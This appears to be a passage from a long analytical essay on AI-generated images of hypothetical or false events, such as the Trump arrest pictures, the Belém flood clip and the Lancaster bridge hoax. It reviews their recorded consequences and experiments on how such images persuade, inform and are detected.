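### An arrest that people expected

In March 2023, New York prosecutors seemed close to charging Donald Trump, who had called on supporters to protest. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, used the image generator Midjourney to make dozens of pictures of police officers seizing Trump and pulling him to the ground. Hyperallergic's *AI Images Visualizing Trump’s Arrest Send Internet Into a Frenzy* quoted the accompanying tweet, "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest", and reported 4.9 million views.

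That sentence served as both an origin label and a status label. Higgins also stated in the thread that the images came from AI. But the pictures were separate files that could be shared without the text. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn't what you think*, found an Instagram post that presented some of them as genuine and had more than 79,000 likes. Some of those likes may have come from people who knew the images were fake or who simply enjoyed them. Some pictures had obvious faults, such as Trump wearing a police utility belt.

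Higgins reported that Midjourney had locked him out, and BuzzFeed News reported that the company had banned the word "arrested". If so, Midjourney's response affected Higgins, who had explained the pictures, and everyone else who needed the word, but it could not reach whoever had removed his explanation.

Soon after Higgins made his pictures, Trump was arrested, but not in the way they showed. He surrendered in New York on April 4, and nobody tackled him. A viewer who came across the pictures later could half-remember the arrest and take them as a record of it. The same could happen with the Hamburg picture after a real storm surge. A later section covers experiments on whether people believe false pictures more readily when they already expect the event.

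### The flood at the climate summit

In 2025, shortly before Belém in the Brazilian Amazon hosted the UN climate summit COP30, a clip circulated in which a reporter stood knee-deep in floodwater and said this was the Belém that "they want to hide from the world". According to Observatory of Information Integrity's *COP disinformation hits record high*, the reporter, the people, the flood and the city were all synthetic, so even the background would not have matched a map of Belém. AFP's *AI-generated disinformation tactics spotted ahead of COP30* (2025) reports that the clip did not disclose its use of AI and that TikTok left it up after researchers flagged it.

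This was a claim about the present from the start, and it never had an explanation that could be lost. It is useful here because the Observatory compares it with two real videos that people had misdescribed.

| Video | What was false | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter in the flood | Everything, made with AI | 460,000 |
| Woman walking to an overpriced summit lodging | The place (Tbilisi) and her story | 1.9 million |
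| Vultures and dirt at Belém's market | The date (two years earlier) | 2 million |

Each of the real videos reached more than four times as many people as the AI clip. Researchers picked the three videos as illustrations, so the comparison cannot show which technique works best in general, but it does show that someone could embarrass the summit without a generative model. That limits how much a refusal would have achieved.

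### Fabricated events with measurable costs

The clearest harm comes from pictures that were false from the start and showed an emergency under way. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices dipped briefly. The dip is easy to see because markets record prices continuously, but only its timing links it to the picture.

On a Wednesday night in December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the north-west of England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture that appeared to show a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped services over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it made safety inspections, and 32 trains were delayed. In the Department for Transport's *Railways*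 (2025), a minister answering a question in Parliament said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. That policy is sensible, and it means that a picture can stop trains without convincing anyone, as long as it is credible enough to be worth checking.

The case of Bellaire High School in Texas shows how reports can exaggerate the harm done by such pictures. On November 10, 2025, an AI-generated picture of the school in flames spread through social media and messaging apps. Click2Houston's *AI-generated photo of Bellaire High School engulfed in flames* (2025) has a headline that attributes the police and fire response to the picture, but the article reports that the fire department was answering a commercial fire alarm, which turned out to be caused by a refrigerant leak. According to Lodhia (2025), in *AI-generated photo of fake fire at Bellaire High School,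 prompts panic*, the alarm went off just after 9am, students evacuated, and the principal wrote to parents about smoke in the athletic wing. The picture then circulated, and several parents called the police and the school district.

The picture added fear and phone calls, though the fire engines would have come without it. Gizmodo's *AI photo of fake fire causes panic at Texas high school* notes that many parents could not quickly ask their children what was going on because a new state law forbids students to use phones in class.

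False footage also circulated during the 2026 Iran war. Its harm is harder to isolate than that of the Lancaster picture, because people saw it alongside footage of real strikes, and someone who fled or panicked might have done so anyway.

### Sorting the cases

The table groups the cases by why viewers had no explanation and gives the worst recorded consequence of each. It includes the Paris film from the previous section.

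| How the explanation went missing | Case | Notice that existed | Recorded consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the picture without the words around it | San Francisco flood | TikTok's AI label | None |
| | Gordon's Bay waves | TikTok's AI label | None |
| | Trump's arrest | The maker's own tweets | 79,000 likes for one false repost |
| Someone cut the film short | Air raid on Paris | Words at the end | About 18,000 views of false posts |
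| Viewers missed or misread it | Flemish secession | Ambiguous caption, clear banner after half an hour | Surge in calls, embassy enquiries |
| | Invasion of Georgia | Spoken notice beforehand | Flight, queues, overloaded phone networks |
| There never was one | Belém flood | None | Angry comments |
| | Bellaire fire | None | Calls from worried parents |
| | Pentagon explosion | None | Brief dip in share prices |
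| | Lancaster bridge | None | 32 delayed trains |

Harm does not follow the grouping closely. The Georgian bulletin did the most damage even though its viewers had an accurate notice, while the only recorded reaction to the Belém clip, which had no notice, was annoyance. In most cases where people did something harmful or wasteful, the imagined event was an urgent danger close to the viewer or to an organisation that had to respond. The flood in the San Francisco clip might have been such a danger for someone with a car parked downtown, but viewers could apparently check for it by looking out of the window.

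This suggests that a generator can judge possible harm better from a request's subject than from its realism. The invented request for a missile strike on the port of Gdańsk would produce a picture like that of the Lancaster bridge, because port staff, insurers and relatives would all have to find out quickly whether it was true. The requested picture of Oxford's High Street without cars would not require anyone to act that evening.

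The grouping is more useful for choosing a remedy. A permanent notice inside the frame, stating that the event has not happened, would have helped in the first three groups, where somebody had explained this but in the wrong place. RTBF's later banner and the caption that Georgia's presidential spokesperson asked for were both notices of this kind, though such a notice can still be cropped or covered. In the last group the makers explained nothing, and at least some of them presumably wanted people to believe the pictures. A generator could have helped there only by refusing or by adding a mark that its user could not remove.

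### What incident records leave out

All these cases are on record because the pictures or broadcasts spread. Nobody counts the ones that misled no one, such as a flood image that a planner showed at a small public meeting. The risk of fulfilling one more ordinary request is roughly the share of all pictures of hypothetical events that misled somebody. Case reports cover only some of the misleading pictures and don't show how many pictures were made in total. Ten known failures would mean a risk of one in a thousand if people had made ten thousand such pictures, and one in ten million if they had made a hundred million. The first risk would justify a good deal of friction for users, while the second would make a general refusal hard to defend.

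M is also incomplete. The Bellaire picture spread partly through messaging apps, where outsiders see very little, and it became news because the police issued a statement. Pictures that mislead a family or a village, or that circulate in languages with few fact-checkers, leave hardly any trace. The records therefore miss many small deceptions and over-represent serious ones, so an average taken from them would make the typical failure look worse than it is.

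Databases built on news reports add errors of their own. The OECD keeps a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are themselves AI-generated. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake Fire Image Causes Panic at Texas High School* (2025) says the hoax caused "emergency responses", repeating the mistake in the headline. The entry also classifies three news articles about the same picture inconsistently. It calls one background information because it found no injury or damage, and another an incident. For the third, the explanation first concludes that the event falls short of an incident and then classifies it as one. Another entry in the monitor, *AI-Generated Fake Images of Donald Trump’s Arrest Spread Misinformation Online* (2023), blames Higgins's pictures for "widespread misinformation", a stronger claim than one misleading Instagram post can support.

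Counts can also overstate disinformation. AFP and DW both reported a 267% surge in disinformation about COP30, amounting to more than 14,000 examples. The Observatory, which produced the figure with a partner organisation, had counted 14,000 occasions on which keywords about the conference appeared alongside words such as "disaster", "joke" and "failure". A sincere complaint about hotel prices could be included. A separate check of 100 posts found lies or disinformation tactics in 30 of them, which is a better measure, though it covers misleading posts of every kind and not only synthetic pictures.

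Fact-checkers can usually establish that a scene is not real, which is what readers need, without finding the person who made it. They may therefore not learn whether that person meant to deceive, a gap that matters particularly for depictions of hypothetical events. The San Francisco and Gordon's Bay clips cannot be classified with any confidence as either hoaxes or honest depictions taken out of context.

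A company that runs a generator could estimate M/N more accurately. It could take a random sample of the pictures of imagined events that it produces, search public platforms for copies some weeks later, and check how many of those copies people had presented as real. The search would miss private messages, and storing users' pictures would raise privacy questions, but the sample would include pictures whether or not they had caused problems.

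## Experiments on whether such images inform and persuade

Hardly any of the makers described so far measured whether their pictures did any good. Researchers can measure this by showing a picture to a randomly chosen group of people and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't shown it.

A picture of a possible future persuades when it changes what viewers support or are willing to do, and informs when it brings their beliefs about the event closer to the best available estimate. It can do one without the other. For example, an image that shows a flood at twice its projected depth may win support for a sea wall while misleading every viewer about how deep the water would be. Most of the experiments have measured persuasion.

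### American streets without cars

Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, tested pictures much like the one in the invented Oxford request. They recruited 3,129 Americans for two studies. In the first, participants read about a hypothetical transport bill, which according to MIT Sloan would spend $500 billion on public transport and walkability and halve car dependency. After each of the bill's three proposals, participants saw a photograph of a well-known American street, such as the I-35 in Austin, and then an "after" screen showing what the proposal would do to it. The "after" screen differed between three randomly assigned groups:

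- a short text describing the change
- a simple cartoon of the change
- a photorealistic picture of the same street, which the researchers had repainted using the inpainting feature of OpenAI's DALL-E 2

The researchers did not tell participants that AI had made the pictures.

On a scale from 1 to 10, mean support for the bill was 6.4 with the photorealistic pictures, 6.0 with the cartoons and 5.4 with text. The standard deviation within each group was about 3 points, so the photorealistic pictures' gain over text was about a third of a standard deviation. More than half of that gain also appeared with the cartoons, which nobody could pass off as camera footage. The comparison with the cartoons is the better test of realism, and there the gain was only 0.4 points. If realism made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance in about one in 28 experiments.

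Republicans responded differently, with mean support of 4.8 for those shown the photorealistic pictures, 3.5 for those shown the cartoons and 3.7 for those given text. Among those who saw the photorealistic pictures, 32.5% said they would sign a petition for the bill, about twice the share in either other group. But only 83 Republicans saw these pictures. The second study used new pictures from another generator, Stable Diffusion, and replicated the overall result, though some of the differences among Republicans were not statistically significant, meaning they could easily be due to chance.

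The second study also tested why the pictures worked. Participants rated how well the material helped them imagine the bill's outcome, and the photorealistic pictures scored 8.4, against 7.0 for text and 6.6 for the cartoons. They also rated how much the bill would improve their own lives, giving 6.0 with the photorealistic pictures, 5.2 with text and 5.4 with the cartoons. In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary on the research, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) point out that the colours, the composition, the people in the scene or the story may explain the results, rather than the realism. Dubey and colleagues accept that their pictures differed in many respects, although they checked that the cartoons and the photorealistic pictures were similarly colourful.

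All the pictures showed the bill working as its supporters hope, and a project called Better Streets AI supplied the prompts for the first set. No group saw a realistic picture of the same street with shuttered shops and an empty bus lane, which would presumably have lowered support. The choice of details matters even when a picture takes no obvious side. *Political Architecture* (2025) used tightly controlled, realistic images in survey experiments and found more support for new buildings that fit the neighbourhood in height and style. If someone asks a generator for "new flats on this corner" without specifying height or style, the image will still show a particular height and style, which may raise or lower support for the scheme.

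### Two opposing reactions to a flooded city

Frightening images have been less effective. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 participants in the United States, which measured people's willingness to make personal sacrifices for climate action on a seven-point scale.

In Study 1, 534 people read a call for climate action. One group saw only the text, a second also saw a schematic AI drawing of a flooded city, and a third saw a detailed picture from the generator Midjourney that resembled a photograph. The cities were modelled on places such as New York and Miami.

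Bünzli and Eppler expected the pictures to set off two reactions that pull in opposite directions. Fear, sadness, guilt and despair should make people more willing to make sacrifices. But a dramatic picture can also feel like an attempt to push the viewer around. Psychologists call the resulting mixture of anger and counter-arguing reactance, and it should make people less willing. For the realistic picture, the estimated links were:

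1. The picture raised the negative emotions by 1.05 points compared with text alone, and each extra point of emotion went with 0.43 points more willingness.
2. The picture raised the feeling that the message threatened one's freedom by 0.83 points. Each point of that feeling went with 0.54 points more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 points less willingness.

Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives its contribution to willingness. The first path contributes 1.05 × 0.43, or about +0.45, and the second 0.83 × 0.54 × (−0.70), or about −0.31. The table gives the same calculation for both kinds of picture in the first two studies.

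| Picture | Through fear and sadness | Through reactance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, schematic drawing | +0.30 | −0.03 | +0.27 |
| Study 1, realistic picture | +0.45 | −0.31 | +0.14 |
| Study 2, schematic drawing | +0.14 | −0.14 | about 0 |
| Study 2, realistic picture | +0.35 | −0.20 | +0.15 |

The differences in the answers were small. In Study 1, mean willingness on a seven-point scale was 4.2 with text alone, 4.6 with the drawing and 4.5 with the realistic picture. The realistic picture's advantage over text was not statistically significant, and the drawing's was significant only before the researchers adjusted for age, gender, politics and experience of disasters. Study 2, with 552 participants and pictures of fires, hurricanes and floods in fictitious cities, found no significant difference between the groups.

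The calculation also has a weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned only the pictures and measured emotions, reactance and willingness in the same survey. Someone who already resents climate campaigns may report both more reactance and less willingness, regardless of which picture they saw.

Bünzli and Eppler tentatively suggest using schematic AI disaster images rather than realistic ones, because the schematic ones provoked less resistance. Study 1 fits that advice, but in Study 2 the drawing's two effects cancelled out and the realistic picture did slightly better. The realistic pictures also had dramatic lighting and other stylised features typical of AI images at the time, and the researchers say they may not look fully photorealistic by current standards. A flood image from a current generator might make viewers less suspicious, or it might make them feel more pressured.

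### When viewers suspect or know that AI made the picture

Study 3 had 1,494 participants and reused the realistic pictures from Study 2. One group saw only text, a second saw text and a picture, and a third saw the same text and picture with the label "created by artificial intelligence". The researchers also asked everyone who saw a picture whether they thought it was a photograph, thought it was AI-generated, or were unsure.

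Willingness averaged 4.8 with text alone. Among people who saw the unlabelled picture, the 148 who took it for a photograph averaged 4.9, and those who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3. The group that saw the label averaged 4.6. Only the suspicious or unsure group was significantly below the text group. In that group and the labelled group, people's sense that their freedom was threatened rose about twice as much as it did among those who took the picture for a photograph, and trust in the sender dropped by about 0.6 points.

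The experiment does not establish that suspicion lowers a campaign's result by half a point or that an honest label recovers some of the loss, because only the label was randomly assigned. People who saw the unlabelled picture judged for themselves whether it was real, and those who distrust climate campaigns may be quicker to suspect a fake. The coefficients also suggest that such prior differences matter. For the doubters, fear and sadness should add 0.35, while reactance should subtract 0.24 and lower trust another 0.17, a net loss of only 0.06. The actual gap was 0.5, so most of it came from something other than these measured reactions, and prior differences between believers and doubters are an obvious candidate.

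A fairer comparison treats everyone who saw the unlabelled picture as one group. If that group was about a third of the sample, its average was roughly 4.5, compared with 4.6 with the label and 4.8 with no picture. On these figures, the label did no harm, and the campaign might have done better without the picture. The comparison is slightly biased towards the label, because the researchers removed 34 people who saw it and still did not identify the image as AI-generated.

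In four studies reported in *Seeing Is Believing?*, Verdi, Moeini-Jazani and Schwarz (2025) found that disclosing the use of AI in environmental appeals lowered the climate risk that people perceived and sharply reduced both financial and other support. People inferred that the advertisement was less authentic, that the organisation was trying to manipulate them and that it cared less about the cause. An intervention designed to counter these inferences restored the perceived risk.

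Wang and Liang (2026) also provide evidence from real spending. They found that projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter did significantly worse because the site began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. However, Kickstarter backers are often paying for something AI helped to make, and may think it is worth less for that reason. People who donate to a climate appeal are not buying the flood it depicts, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over.

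These findings may be compatible with Study 3. Most people in that study who saw the unlabelled picture already doubted it, so those who saw the label learned little from it. People would learn more from a label on a picture that nobody would otherwise doubt, and the label could weaken the picture's effect more. If so, honest labelling will weaken pictures more as generators improve, and campaigners will be more tempted to crop the label out. All these notices were origin labels. A status label stating that the flood follows the city's own flood map might make the same picture seem much less manipulative.

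### Familiar places

Campaigners often set a disaster in a place their audience knows because they expect this to make a remote risk feel closer, the same theory behind ClimateGAN. Friman and Elishar (2026), in *AI-Driven Climate Disaster Simulations and Public Engagement in Agro-Ecological Risk Contexts*, showed 402 Israelis four AI-generated films, each 90 to 130 seconds long. Two films depicted wildfires and two depicted tsunamis, with one of each set in Israel and the other abroad. The researchers told participants that AI had made the films, then had them rank the films from most to least powerful by the fear they caused, worry about the future, personal relevance and willingness to act.

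The films set in Israel ranked higher than those set abroad on all four measures. For willingness to act, where 1 is the strongest rank, the Israeli wildfire film averaged 1.61 and the Israeli tsunami film 2.01, while the films set abroad averaged between 3.06 and 3.32.

The design cannot support any claim about AI film as such, because the study had no comparison film shot by a crew, no group that watched no film, and no questions before the viewing. Rankings also don't show how strongly viewers reacted. The average rank of four films is always 2.5, so one film would have come first even if none of them had affected anyone. Friman and Elishar acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI generation from that of storytelling or local setting. The study does support the unsurprising finding that Israelis find a disaster in Israel more relevant than one elsewhere.

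An earlier experiment in Hong Kong had a more useful design. It used a 3D simulation of a storm surge, modelled on Typhoon Mangkut of 2018 but with a higher sea level and a track that made it worse for the city. Van Gevelt, McAdoo and colleagues (2023), in *Using virtual simulations of future extreme weather events to communicate climate change*, found that the simulation slightly lowered people's perception of the risk and their efforts to limit climate change. Pallister (2023), in *No easy way to communicate the impacts of climate change, says study*, reports that the sample was 1,507 residents and that the negative reaction came mainly from climate sceptics.

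Van Gevelt suspected that the simulation's crude look was partly to blame, and the team planned a more realistic version in virtual reality. The choice of place may also have mattered. The team showed flooding in Central, the business district, because everyone would recognise it. But in the modelling Central was only mildly affected, while parts of Kowloon and the New Territories, where many participants lived, were affected much more severely. Those participants therefore saw a familiar place flooded, but not their own neighbourhood. Someone who had expected Central to suffer more could also reasonably have become less worried, and a researcher who measures only concern would count that as a failure.

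The same ambiguity arises with maps. PreventionWeb, the UN's website on disaster risk, summarises research in which maps of projected sea-level rise made at-risk coastal residents less concerned. Information about how the rising sea would affect commuting instead raised perceived harm by 0.23 points on a four-point scale.

Written stories can also make a possible future feel close. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a given policy. Participants in one experiment imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants, and those in the other imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Writing their own story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Despite these similar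 gains, support for the related policies rose by only 0.16 in the first experiment, compared with 0.54 in the second. For anyone worried about context loss, a written story is also safer in one respect, because it cannot circulate as footage.

The participants in these experiments knew that they were writing with AI, and the stories made the risk feel closer even to people with unfavourable views of AI. That fits Bünzli and Eppler's suggestion that people are most likely to resist AI pictures of climate disasters when an organisation uses them on the public. They note earlier work in which people who made their own pictures responded with reflection, sadness and curiosity rather than resistance. If they are right, the Hamburg resident who generates a picture of the flooded promenade for their own use may get more out of it than people who see the same picture in a leaflet.

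### Why the results clash

| Experiment | Scene | Place | Did viewers know AI made it? | Effect compared with no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Hopeful | Real American streets | Not told | Support for a bill rose by 1 point out of 10 |
| Bünzli and Eppler, Studies 1 and 2 | Frightening | Invented or loosely modelled cities | No label | No clear change in willingness to make sacrifices |
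| Bünzli and Eppler, Study 3 | Frightening | Invented cities | One group told | Lower among people who suspected AI, no clear change with a label |
| Van Gevelt and colleagues | Frightening | Real district of Hong Kong | Visible computer simulation | Slight fall in perceived risk |
| Friman and Elishar | Frightening | Israel or abroad | All told | Not measured |

Failing to disclose the use of AI cannot by itself explain the difference. The pictures of car-free streets and those in the first two disaster studies were all unlabeled, but only the street pictures clearly increased support. Showing a real place does not seem to be enough either. The Hong Kong simulation did so and backfired, although it was also much cruder than the pictures of American streets.

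The mood of the scene could still explain the different results. Bünzli and Eppler suggest that realistic AI images may work for climate solutions but not for disasters, and a pleasant street gives viewers little reason to feel pressured. But the proposals also differed. The transport bill offered participants something, and they rated how much it would improve their lives, while the climate appeals asked them to give something up. A picture of a flood might be more persuasive in support of a new flood barrier than in support of a higher petrol tax. Concern about climate change was also high in every group of the disaster experiments, including those who saw no picture, so the images could not have raised it much.

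Nobody has varied these features together. To separate their effects, an experimenter would need to show people hopeful and frightening versions of the same real street, with and without a label, and ask everyone the same policy question. Until someone does this, the one-point gain from the car-free streets is a poor guide to the effect of the Hamburg or Gdańsk pictures.

### What viewers learned about the risk

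None of the experiments with AI-generated pictures measured whether viewers came to understand the risk more accurately. The closest evidence comes from research on photographs, maps and computer models.

In *The Influence of Flooding Imagery and Party Cues on Perceived Threat*, Hart, Feldman and colleagues compared vivid pictures of flooding, such as a photograph of a flooded house, with statistical maps of flood risk. According to Rutgers' *Analyzing Impact of Climate Flooding Images and Political Cues in News Coverage*, 4,408 American adults read a news article with one kind of picture or none. The photographs made flooding seem more threatening, but the maps had no effect. The photographs did not directly change people's intention to take political action, and all the effects were small.

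Unlike a photograph of one house, a flood-risk map shows where floods are likely. The readers who became more worried had therefore responded to the picture with the least information about their chances of being flooded. The experiment cannot show whether their new level of worry was more or less accurate. Feldman thinks people may have trouble interpreting flood-risk maps.

Dinesh, Dabiri and Behzadan (2025), in *The Influence of Information Source and Modality on Flood Risk Perception*, found a similar result with 796 participants. Photographs of past floods made the risk seem more severe than maps from Climate Central or NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, did. The published example of those maps showed a sea-level rise of ten metres, which would be far worse than an ordinary flood. The photographs did not improve participants' ratings of their own understanding of the risk or change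 how likely they were to buy insurance or take precautions. The sample was unusual, since 71% of participants were men and 95% had experienced a flood.

People's ratings of their own understanding are a weak measure of it. In *Submerse* (2023), 80 students saw a simulated hurricane flood on a fictitious campus after hearing a storm forecast. They generally agreed that seeing the water helped them grasp the flood's severity, but the researchers did not test whether they had grasped it.

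*360CityGML* (2025) is the clearest test of realism. It added officially predicted flooding to a 3D model of the streets of Akihabara, a district of Tokyo. Twenty-seven participants steered a figure through nine streets. Some streets had plain grey buildings, some had still photographs on the walls, and some had real 360-degree video projected onto the walls. Participants estimated the depth of the water at both ends of each street.

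The average error in judging the depth was 17.6 centimetres with the plain buildings, 16.3 with the still photographs and 20.0 with the video, and the differences were not statistically significant. Yet nine participants said that the video gave them a more intuitive sense of the flood, and one said, "I could really feel how high the water would reach". Most participants judged the depth against the figure they were steering, whose height never changed. A person of known height in the picture may therefore help viewers judge a flood's depth more than photographic detail does.

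The best format also depends on the question. *Comparison of Traditional (2D) and Stereoscopic (3D) Flood Visualization* (Ellis, Kweon and Kenney, 2026) asked 52 people nine questions about a modelled flood at a street corner in Baltimore. Participants found a 3D view from eye level the most helpful for deciding whether it was safe to walk through the intersection, and rated the ordinary map unhelpful for that. For counting flooded vacant lots, the map and the aerial view were best. The average answer was 24.4 lots when the model gave 24, but everyone had seen every format, so the experiment cannot show which one taught them the number. A resident who asks a generator for a flooded street may need a map or aerial view as well as a photorealistic scene.

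Experiments on street redesigns have also tested memory. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people the same facts about a plan to add bike lanes and greenery and reduce parking, adapted from a real plan in Lausanne. Half read text with still pictures, and half watched narrated 360-degree video that tied each fact to a landmark along the street. The video group remembered more, though the narration and landmarks may have helped as much as the realism. They also describe an earlier experiment with an immersive display of a park design. People who saw the display recalled more, but not more accurately, and it did not change the result of the local ballot, in which 1,302 residents voted.

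## Experiments on belief and perceived likelihood

People who see the Hamburg picture without its caption may take it for a photograph of a real flood, and even those who know it is invented may come away thinking such a flood is more likely than it is. Psychologists have studied both reactions, but seldom with pictures of possible futures, so most of the evidence here comes from research on related topics.

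### Telling generated scenes from real ones

In a typical experiment people see a mixture of real and generated items, half of each, and say which is which, so guessing would make them right 50% of the time. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, each 8 to 12 seconds long, to 87 people who had no professional experience of AI or video production. The clips looked like films, historical footage or nature footage, and viewers could replay them as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time, but their success in spotting the generated clips depended heavily on how the researchers had made them:

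- 79% for clips that animated a still picture, made with LTX Video
- 49% for real footage that a model had extended beyond the edges of the frame, made with Wan VACE
- 43% for clips made from a text prompt alone, with Google's Veo 3

Viewers judged the Veo 3 clips to be real 57% of the time and the real clips only 64% of the time. Each method used a different model and supplied only six clips, so the ranking may reflect differences between the models more than differences between the methods.

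Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tend to assume video is synthetic. Their figures support this only for nature footage, where viewers called more than half of the real clips AI-generated. Across the whole set, viewers called about 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones AI-generated, which is slightly less than half overall.

The closest test to the Gdańsk request is in Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, which continued the scene. Twenty reviewers then watched real and generated clips in random order and labelled each one "real", "generated" or "uncertain".

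The reviewers recognised 60.3% of the generated clips and called 33.9% of them real. They also called 22.8% of the real clips generated. Because they had three answers to choose from, it is better to compare the 60.3% with the 22.8% than with 50%. The gap shows that reviewers could tell generated clips from real ones to some extent, but it was much smaller for the best generators. Reviewers recognised only 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0 and called 51.9% of them real.

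All five reviewers judged 633 of the 16,038 generated clips they reviewed to be real, or about 4%. Even this low rate is a concern because a hoaxer can make fifty clips and post the two most convincing.

Results for partly altered video and for still images vary more. The 80 participants in *FakeParts* (2025) were right about video clips 75.3% of the time, but had more trouble with subtle changes such as inpainting, the technique in the Hamburg example. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Pavão (2025) chose difficult cases, mostly portraits, for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and his 165 users were right 54% of the time. In an older study, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people classified 61.3% of images correctly.

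| Study | Material | Generated items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Still images, 2023 | 56% | 67% |
| *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* | Still images | 76% | 74% |
| Pavão | Difficult still images | 54% for both together | |
| *FakeParts* | Partly altered and generated video | 75% for both together | |
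| Sarfraz and colleagues | Short silent clips | 57% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | Clips of crises | 60% | 72% |

The table cannot show whether people are getting worse at telling AI images from photographs, because each team chose its material differently and accuracy varies widely from picture to picture. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% on individual AI images and from 28% to 92% on individual photographs.

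All these people knew that some items were fake and were looking for signs of it. Someone scrolling through a feed is not looking for fakes and would probably do worse. But a feed shows who posted a clip and what others say about it, context that Liang and colleagues acknowledge their reviewers lacked. People also misjudge their skill at spotting AI video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used 21 matched pairs of AI and human-made videos, reports that overconfidence is associated with intentions to share.

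Software does not reliably detect generated video either. Liang and colleagues also tested five configurations of AI models trained specifically for this task, which recognised an average of 46.0% of the generated clips in their original form. The researchers then imitated reposting by re-encoding the clips, shrinking them, lowering the frame rate and adding an invented news badge. After these changes, the detectors recognised 1.4%. On re-encoded clips, the badge alone cut the share from 29.9% to 14.0%. BNS Media's mark on the Gordon's Bay waves was a similar addition.

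### What makes a false claim with a picture believable

A person can misjudge a picture and still doubt the claim attached to it. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied belief in the claim. They wrote a false headline for each of 20 photograph-like Midjourney pictures from Reddit and added 20 real news photographs with true headlines. The topics were animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. They left out politics and health so that existing opinions would interfere less.

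The 212 participants, all living in the United States, went through these steps:

1. They saw each image without a label and rated how surprising and how realistic it was. Then they saw its headline and rated how much evidence the image provided for it.
2. They saw all 40 pairs again and rated their belief in each headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).
3. They read, for every headline and without the image, a statement that it was true or that it was false.
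4. They rated the headlines again, still without images.
5. About a week later they tried to remember which headlines were true.

Average belief at step 2 was 4.14 for the false headlines and 4.81 for the true ones, so participants barely told them apart. With the other ratings held constant, belief in a false headline rose by 0.36 points for each extra point participants gave the image for realism, and by 0.29 for each extra point for evidence. Rating an image three points higher on both would correspond to nearly two points more belief.

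These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned realism. A picture of an ordinary event may look more realistic because the event is ordinary. It helps that participants rated realism before they saw the headline. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* (2026) reports a similar association. Its 292 British participants were more likely to judge AI-generated disinformation images authentic when the images looked realistic, though they were less confident in those judgements. The images' emotional intensity made no significant difference.

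The correction at step 3 lowered average belief in the false headlines from 4.14 to 2.13. After the correction, the image's realism and evidence no longer affected belief. In the memory test, an average of 6.9 days later, participants rated each headline from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), with 5 meaning no recollection. Realism and evidence again made no difference, and Guo and colleagues describe the corrections as generally memorable.

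That is good news for fact-checkers, with some qualifications. At step 4 the researchers told participants to answer on the basis of the corrections they had just read, so the fall to 2.13 partly measures whether people had taken in the instruction. The later analyses also held initial belief constant, so they leave out any effect a realistic image had by raising that belief. Each additional point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more initial belief, and each additional point of initial belief with 0.16 points less accurate memory a week later. Multiplying these figures gives a lasting effect of only about 0.06 points per point of realism. More importantly, everyone in the experiment received every correction, while in ordinary life people who see a false post may never see the fact-check.

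Guo and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 150 people rated their belief in headlines without first examining the images. They believed the false headlines slightly more than people who had examined the images (4.41 against 4.14), and the true ones about the same. Examining an image closely may therefore slightly reduce belief in false headlines.

Every headline in these experiments came with a picture, so the results do not show how much the picture added to the words. Hameleers and van der Meer, in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared formats with 982 American adults in December 2023. The false stories said that a missile had brought down the missing airliner MH370 and that Russia and Ukraine had made peace. Some participants read only text, some also saw an AI-generated still, and some saw a real video taken out of context. The AI stills were rarely more convincing than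 text alone. The real video was, but only for the Ukraine story. Fact-checks worked about equally well for all formats. Image generators have improved much since 2023, so the result for the stills may be out of date, but it fits what happened at the Belém summit, where misdescribed real videos drew more attention than the many synthetic ones.

The pictures of Trump's arrest also raised the possibility that people believe a false picture more readily when they already expect the event, but the evidence for this is thin. Guo and colleagues found that how surprising an image seemed did not predict belief after accounting for realism and evidence, though a surprising image is not quite the same as an unexpected event. In an exploratory analysis, Hameleers and van der Meer found that participants' partisan beliefs about an issue made false stories about it more credible.

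### Imagining an event and judging it likely

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone estimating the divorce rate might think of divorces among their friends. This often works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when an example is memorable for some other reason.

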